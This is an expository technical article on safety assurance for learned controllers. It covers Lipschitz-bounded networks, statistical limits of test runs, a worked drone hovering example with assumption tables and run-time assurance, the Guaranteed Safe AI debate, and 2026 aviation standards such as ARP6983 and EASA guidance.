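*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) limits the network's output instead of its sensitivity. The test bench uses three masses, springs and a gap to imitate a car's powertrain, with the gap representing play between gears. When the drive force changes direction, the parts cross the gap and collide, which causes vibration. A conventional controller designed on a nominal model provides the main command, and a network trained on randomly varied simulated plants adds a correction.

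Five networks, trained from different random starting points, ran on the bench without further tuning. The table gives the average tracking error for two gap sizes, each with its own reference signal.

| Controller | Error with a 5 mm gap | Error with a 7.5 mm gap |
|---|---|---|
| conventional controller and network | 0.234 | 0.361 |
| conventional controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| network alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
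| no control | 0.739 | 1.119 |

The combination reduced the error by 11 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second, compared with the conventional controller alone. The five networks differed very little. However, Yonezawa and colleagues give only one value for the conventional controller, so it is hard to tell whether the 2 percent reduction exceeds the normal variation between runs.

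The theorem by Yonezawa and colleagues limits how far the state can eventually be from its target, using a calculation similar to the one for a tube. If a nominal loop with one state has a rate of 0.9, and each step the network adds at most ū and the model error at most δ, the state eventually stays within (ū + δ)/0.1 of the target, or arbitrarily close to that limit. The network affects this limit only through ū, so they conclude that it cannot destabilize the loop.

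This conclusion requires a fixed bound on the model error, but an error in a mass or damping coefficient grows with the state. If the real loop multiplies the state by 0.95, the model error is 0.05 times the state. Suppose this description holds only while the state is below 3, so that δ is 0.15. With ū = 0.1, the limit on the state is 2.5, and the proof works for a loop that starts within it. With ū = 0.2, the limit is 3.5, so the network could push the state above 3, where δ is no longer valid.

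Yonezawa and colleagues justify their bound with the stiffness of the springs, the width of the gap and the range of parameters used in training. They did not measure the model error on the bench. They suspect that nonlinear springs and motor friction, which the simulation left out, made the controller overshoot more than expected.

### What test runs can support

Suppose a machine completes 100 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 percent, the probability of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8 percent. An engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. With more failure-free runs, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

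| Runs | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

Even the best result in the F1/10 tests, ten safe runs out of ten, is consistent with a crash rate of one in four runs. If each run lasts 7 seconds, a failure rate of 3 percent per run means a crash about every four minutes of operation. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of operation without a failure.

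These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. The verified network completed nine of its ten runs with the corridor's surfaces covered, but crashed in every run in the unmodified corridor. More runs in the covered corridor would have measured its failure rate there more precisely, but would not have revealed the danger in the unmodified one. The runs also have to be independent. A hundred runs on one afternoon with the same battery and lighting provide only one sample of each. If an engineer changes the controller after a failure, the count of runs has to start again.

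Tests that deliberately make conditions worse can reveal more than repeated normal runs. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, recommend adding delay and noise, lowering the controller's update rate, changing the friction and switching off some of the sensors. They also recommend reporting the computer's slowest response times as well as the average, because a rare long delay can destabilize a fast car. In the F1/10 study, a simulation with five missing rays showed differences between networks that had looked almost equally good with the surfaces covered.

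Maghsoumi and Fallah warn that the controller that performs best in simulation may not be the best on the machine. In the powertrain experiment, for example, the conventional controller alone had a slightly lower average error than the combination over 100 randomly chosen simulated plants, but the combination did better in both cases on the test bench.

Engineers can also use test runs to check the assumptions of a proof directly. A 7-second run of the F1/10 car has only one outcome, crash or no crash, but it includes 70 scans of 21 distances each, or 1,470 readings to compare with the LiDAR model. A single missing ray shows that the model is incomplete, even if the car takes the turn safely.

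## What a deployment claim must state

Engineers can check a proof's assumptions only if someone has written them down, each with a number. Take an invented machine, a small drone that hovers at a fixed point beside a building to inspect it. An ordinary flight controller keeps the drone level and carries out speed commands. A second controller measures the drone's distance x from its target in one direction, in metres, and many times per second sends the speed command

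−x + φ(x)

in metres per second. Here φ is a learned correction, a network without memory whose construction gives it a Lipschitz bound L of 0.5. The software subtracts the network's output at zero, so φ(0) = 0. The command therefore always points toward the target, and its size is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the distance, up to a limit of 1 m/s. The other two directions have controllers of the same kind.

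The real drone doesn't follow these commands exactly. Suppose it moves at 0.8 to 1.2 times the commanded speed, and each command uses a position reading that is up to 0.25 seconds old and off by up to 0.05 m. Suppose also that wind and other disturbances change the speed by up to 0.2 m/s. The drone then never moves faster than 1.2 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.4 m/s.

How far can it stray? At 0.9 m from the target, it was at least 0.55 m away when the sensor took the reading, because it can move at most 0.35 m in a quarter of a second. With the reading error, the controller used a distance of at least 0.5 m and commanded at least 0.25 m/s toward the target. Even the weakest response to this is 0.2 m/s, which cancels the strongest wind. A drone that starts within 0.9 m of its target therefore stays within 0.9 m. In general, the limit is

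reading error + top speed × age of reading + wind effect / (weakest response × (1 − L))

or 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.9 m. In three directions, this gives a cube 1.8 m wide for the drone's centre.

### The table of assumptions

| Assumption | Number | Evidence | What reveals a failure in flight | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction respects its Lipschitz bound | L = 0.5 | the construction, and a recalculation from the stored weights | a checksum of the weights before take-off | stay on the ground |
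| The drone follows speed commands | 0.8 to 1.2 times the command | flights with slow and fast commands, with the lightest and heaviest loads | a speed that recent commands and 0.2 m/s of wind effect cannot explain | switch off the correction and land |
| Commands use fresh readings | at most 0.25 s old, including motor response | the longest delays measured on the drone's own computer and motors | time stamps, checked by a separate timer | a second processor lands the drone |
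| Position readings are accurate | within 0.05 m | comparison with a surveying instrument at similar sites | disagreement with a sensor of another type | land using the other sensor |
| Disturbances are small | at most 0.2 m/s | flights in measured wind up to the operator's limit | the same speed check as for commands | switch off the correction and land |
| The motors are strong enough | 1 m/s in any direction | thrust tests with the weakest permitted battery | battery voltage and motor speeds | land before the voltage reaches its limit |
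| The flight starts inside the volume | within 0.9 m of the target | a check before the correction switches on | the position reading | leave the correction off |

The network's construction provides evidence for only the first row. The speed check can't distinguish a weak response from strong wind, but this distinction isn't needed because the drone lands in both cases.

The formula also shows how much a wrong number would cost.

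| Changed assumption | Limit on the distance |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 m |
| response as weak as 0.6 times the command | 1.07 m |
| wind effect of up to 0.3 m/s | 1.18 m |
| readings up to 0.5 s old | 1.25 m |
| Lipschitz bound of 0.9 | 2.9 m |
| Lipschitz bound of 1 | none |

A correction with a bound of 1 could cancel the −x term, and the drone would drift with the wind. This proof therefore needs the built-in guarantee, although it is only one row of seven. Without any correction, the limit would be 0.65 m. Allowing for every network that satisfies the bound adds 0.25 m to the volume, and the operator has to decide whether the better performance justifies the larger volume.

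Schoellig and colleagues make a comparison similar to the drone's table, but for whole families of learning methods instead of one machine. They list the guarantee each family can offer, the prior knowledge it requires and how it estimates its errors. They list no intrinsic guarantee for reinforcement learning without a plant model. An engineer could still train the drone's correction with such a method, because the 0.9 m limit doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen.

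### Three wordings

The claim "the network is stable" depends only on the first row of the table, and "stable" has no clear meaning for a network without memory. An accurate claim would be that the correction changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre. This bound covers only the network's output, so it holds even if the motors are broken.

The claim "the loop is stable for this set of plants" also needs the rows on the response to commands, the age of the readings and the motors. The set contains every drone that flies at 0.8 to 1.2 times the commanded speed, where the command is based on a reading up to 0.25 seconds old. By the small-gain argument for delays, the loop is stable if the product of the steepest slope, the strongest response and the longest delay is below 1. Here the product is 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, so the drone settles at its target in still air with accurate readings.

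This second claim sets no limit on where the drone goes in wind. If a gale changes the drone's speed by 1 m/s and the drone responds at 0.8 times the command, the strongest command, 1 m/s, offsets only 0.8 m/s of that change. The stability claim remains true even though the drone drifts away at 0.2 m/s for as long as the gale lasts.

"The drone stays inside this volume under these conditions" needs all seven rows. The conditions have to be ones that an operator can check. Nobody can read "a wind effect of at most 0.2 m/s" off an instrument before take-off, so the test flights have to establish which wind speed produces that effect. The finished claim might be:

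"This drone keeps its centre within 0.9 m of its target in each direction when it carries at most 200 g, its battery is above 30 percent, and the wind is below 5 m/s."

It should also identify the hardware, the software and the stored weights, since a change to any of them can invalidate a row.

Most of the evidence comes from tests, so the claim must also state a failure rate. If each of the seven assumptions fails in at most one flight in 1,000, then at most seven flights in 1,000 will have a failed assumption, even if the failures are related. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 for just one assumption takes about 3,000 independent flights in which it never fails, so a developer who has made 50 flights can't justify claiming that rate.

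### Handing control to a simpler controller

The last two columns of the table describe run-time assurance. A monitor watches the machine and, when something is wrong, switches control to a simpler controller that engineers understand better. Unlike a safety filter, which corrects individual commands, run-time assurance replaces the controller.

The proof gives a threshold for the monitor. If every assumption holds, the true distance never exceeds 0.9 m and the reading never exceeds 0.95 m, so a reading above 0.95 m shows that an assumption has failed.

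A separate calculation shows whether the backup can still save the drone. Suppose the drone's centre must stay within 2 m of the target, switching takes 0.3 seconds, and the backup brakes at 2 m/s². When the reading reaches 0.95 m, the true distance is at most 1.0 m. At its top speed of 1.4 m/s, the drone covers 0.42 m before the switch and 0.49 m while braking, so it stops at 1.91 m. But that top speed came from the assumptions, and one of them has just failed. If a gust has pushed the drone to 2 m/s, it stops at 2.6 m, outside the limit.

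A better monitor uses the measured speed v away from the target and switches as soon as

distance + 0.3v + v²/4

reaches 2 m. At 2 m/s, it switches at 0.4 m instead of 1.0 m. It still relies on the speed not rising during the 0.3 seconds.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a general version, the black-box simplex architecture. The system checks only that the advanced controller keeps the machine in states from which the backup can recover, looking at least two steps ahead. If the second step would leave that region, the backup takes over after the first. The safety argument no longer needs a proof that the advanced controller is safe, so it no longer needs the network's Lipschitz bound. The bound may still be useful, since the backup takes over less often when the controller rarely approaches the edge of that region.

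The safety argument then depends on the backup and the monitor. The backup needs its own table, whose rows must hold in the conditions that caused the switch. A weak battery, for example, reduces the braking of both controllers. The monitor needs information that doesn't fail when the controller's does. If the position reading freezes at 0.3 m, a monitor that uses the same reading never reacts. A monitor on the F1/10 racing car that used only the LiDAR would have received the same false distances as the network. The switching must also be safe, because repeated changes between two stabilizing controllers can destabilize a machine. One solution is to let the monitor switch only once per flight, after which the drone lands.

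### Can anyone guarantee what a physical machine does?

Even with all seven rows filled in, the drone's claim depends on facts about motors and weather. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a claim a guarantee.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The proposed approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the model. The paper argues against relying on tests because nobody can test every input and every future environment. It is about systems much more capable than a flight controller, but the drone's proof has the same parts, with the assumed ranges as the world model and the cube as the specification.

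Critics, including Andrew Dickson, object that a proof is about symbols and that its conclusion about the world is only as good as the model. They argue that real environments are so complex that engineers can at best prove something about a rough approximation over a short period. Engineers would also have to show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or altered parts.

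Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but answers that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. The drone's model only places the response to a command between 0.8 and 1.2 times the command, so it is correct for a drone that responds at 1.07 times the command, or one whose response varies within that range during the flight.

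However, a range that is claimed to be sound may not be, because measurements cannot establish an upper bound without an assumption about the plant. For example, a motor that overheats may respond at 0.7 times the command. In Ammann's robotics example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified error bound. Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real data deviate from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

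Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers monitoring an excellent idea, but he replied to Ammann that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but the drone's guarantee is conditional. The proof shows that the drone stays in the cube if the seven assumptions hold. Monitoring is still useful because it checks whether they hold, which the proof can't do.

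Some of the disagreement is about what "guarantee" means. Martinez Suñe denies that the approach guarantees a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities. One researcher who works on the approach commented under Ammann's essay that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the proofs are just one of several layers of protection. The claim about the drone could avoid the problem by stating its conditions and failure rate instead of using the word.

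The rest of the disagreement is about which machines have usable models. Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as control problems in electrical grids, and less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, adds that engineers can design systems so that simple models are adequate. The drone's command limit does this by capping the speed at 1.4 m/s, which limits how far the drone can move on an old reading. A drone above an empty yard is thus a plausible candidate for a volume claim. If people walk below it and the claim is that nobody gets hurt, the model also has to cover what those people do.

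Dalrymple and his co-authors also suggest limiting a claim in time. The system runs for a fixed period and must then pass verification again, shut down or enter a safe mode. For the drone, this could mean repeating the response and thrust tests after every 50 flights, because rotor wear slowly changes the values in those rows.

### Official rules and standards in 2026

Aviation authorities have long required stability margins. Junnarkar and colleagues note that US Federal Aviation Administration regulations include gain and phase margins. The customary values, 6 decibels of gain and 45 degrees of phase, come from the American military specification MIL-F-9490 and its successor, SAE's AS94900, which set other values for structural vibrations and for flight near the speed limit.

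A built-in Lipschitz bound is useful evidence for such a margin. For small motions near the target, the drone's steepest slope and strongest response give a loop gain of at most 1.8 per second. At that gain, the 0.25-second delay reduces the phase margin from 90 degrees to 64 degrees. The gain margin is a factor of 3.5, or about 11 decibels. Both margins pass, and they hold for every correction that training could produce.

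These margins are for a linear loop, so they don't cover large motions, where the network's slope varies. A disk margin of 0.83, in the version for nonlinear loops, would meet the customary figures for large motions too. But the neural controller that Junnarkar and colleagues trained is certified only for a disk margin of 0.353.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for learned systems because their developers start from data instead of requirements. In ordinary software, an auditor can trace each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can do this for a network's individual weights. A built-in bound restores some of this traceability. If a requirement limits the correction's slope to 0.5, the auditor can trace that requirement to the network's construction.

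The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint document for learned systems, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It was still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026. The first issue covers only networks that developers train on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and that don't change in operation. It also excludes functions above development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so it can't be used where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The organisations left reinforcement learning for a second issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate analysis of that topic targeted for June 2027.

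Unlike a built-in guarantee, this scope depends on the training method. The first issue could apply to the drone's correction if engineers train it to imitate a slower controller, but not if they train the same network by reinforcement learning, even though the bound and the 0.9 m limit are identical. It also excludes controllers that receive new weights during operation, even if a theorem covers the updates. Within the scope, the bound could support a robustness requirement, but the draft bases safety largely on measured performance, which a Lipschitz bound doesn't establish.

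The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on rules for a broader range of systems. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and operations where there may be no human present. The agency took comments on the draft until August 12.

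In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects developers to show that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The amount of evidence should match the risk. The paper's suggested questions for applicants correspond closely to the drone's table. They include what the domain's boundaries are, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect degraded performance after deployment.

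EASA also maintains that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. This is right for most behaviour, but a built-in bound holds for any data. The bound could therefore count as evidence of robustness, one of the properties EASA asks about. An earlier EASA research project examined robustness guarantees, whether the data represent real operation, and whether a model performs well on new data. A Lipschitz bound provides no evidence on how well the data represent real operation, and it doesn't show that the correction helps.

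The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that finish learning before use from systems that continue to learn in operation. A fixed correction with a built-in bound belongs to the first group. Its bound would be evidence about the component, as under EASA's approach.

For road vehicles, UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe for its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for an assurance argument. In either argument, a built-in bound could support the claim that small input errors cause only small changes in a command. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that the vehicle responds as modeled, that its sensors detect obstacles, and that it can stop safely when the sensors fail.
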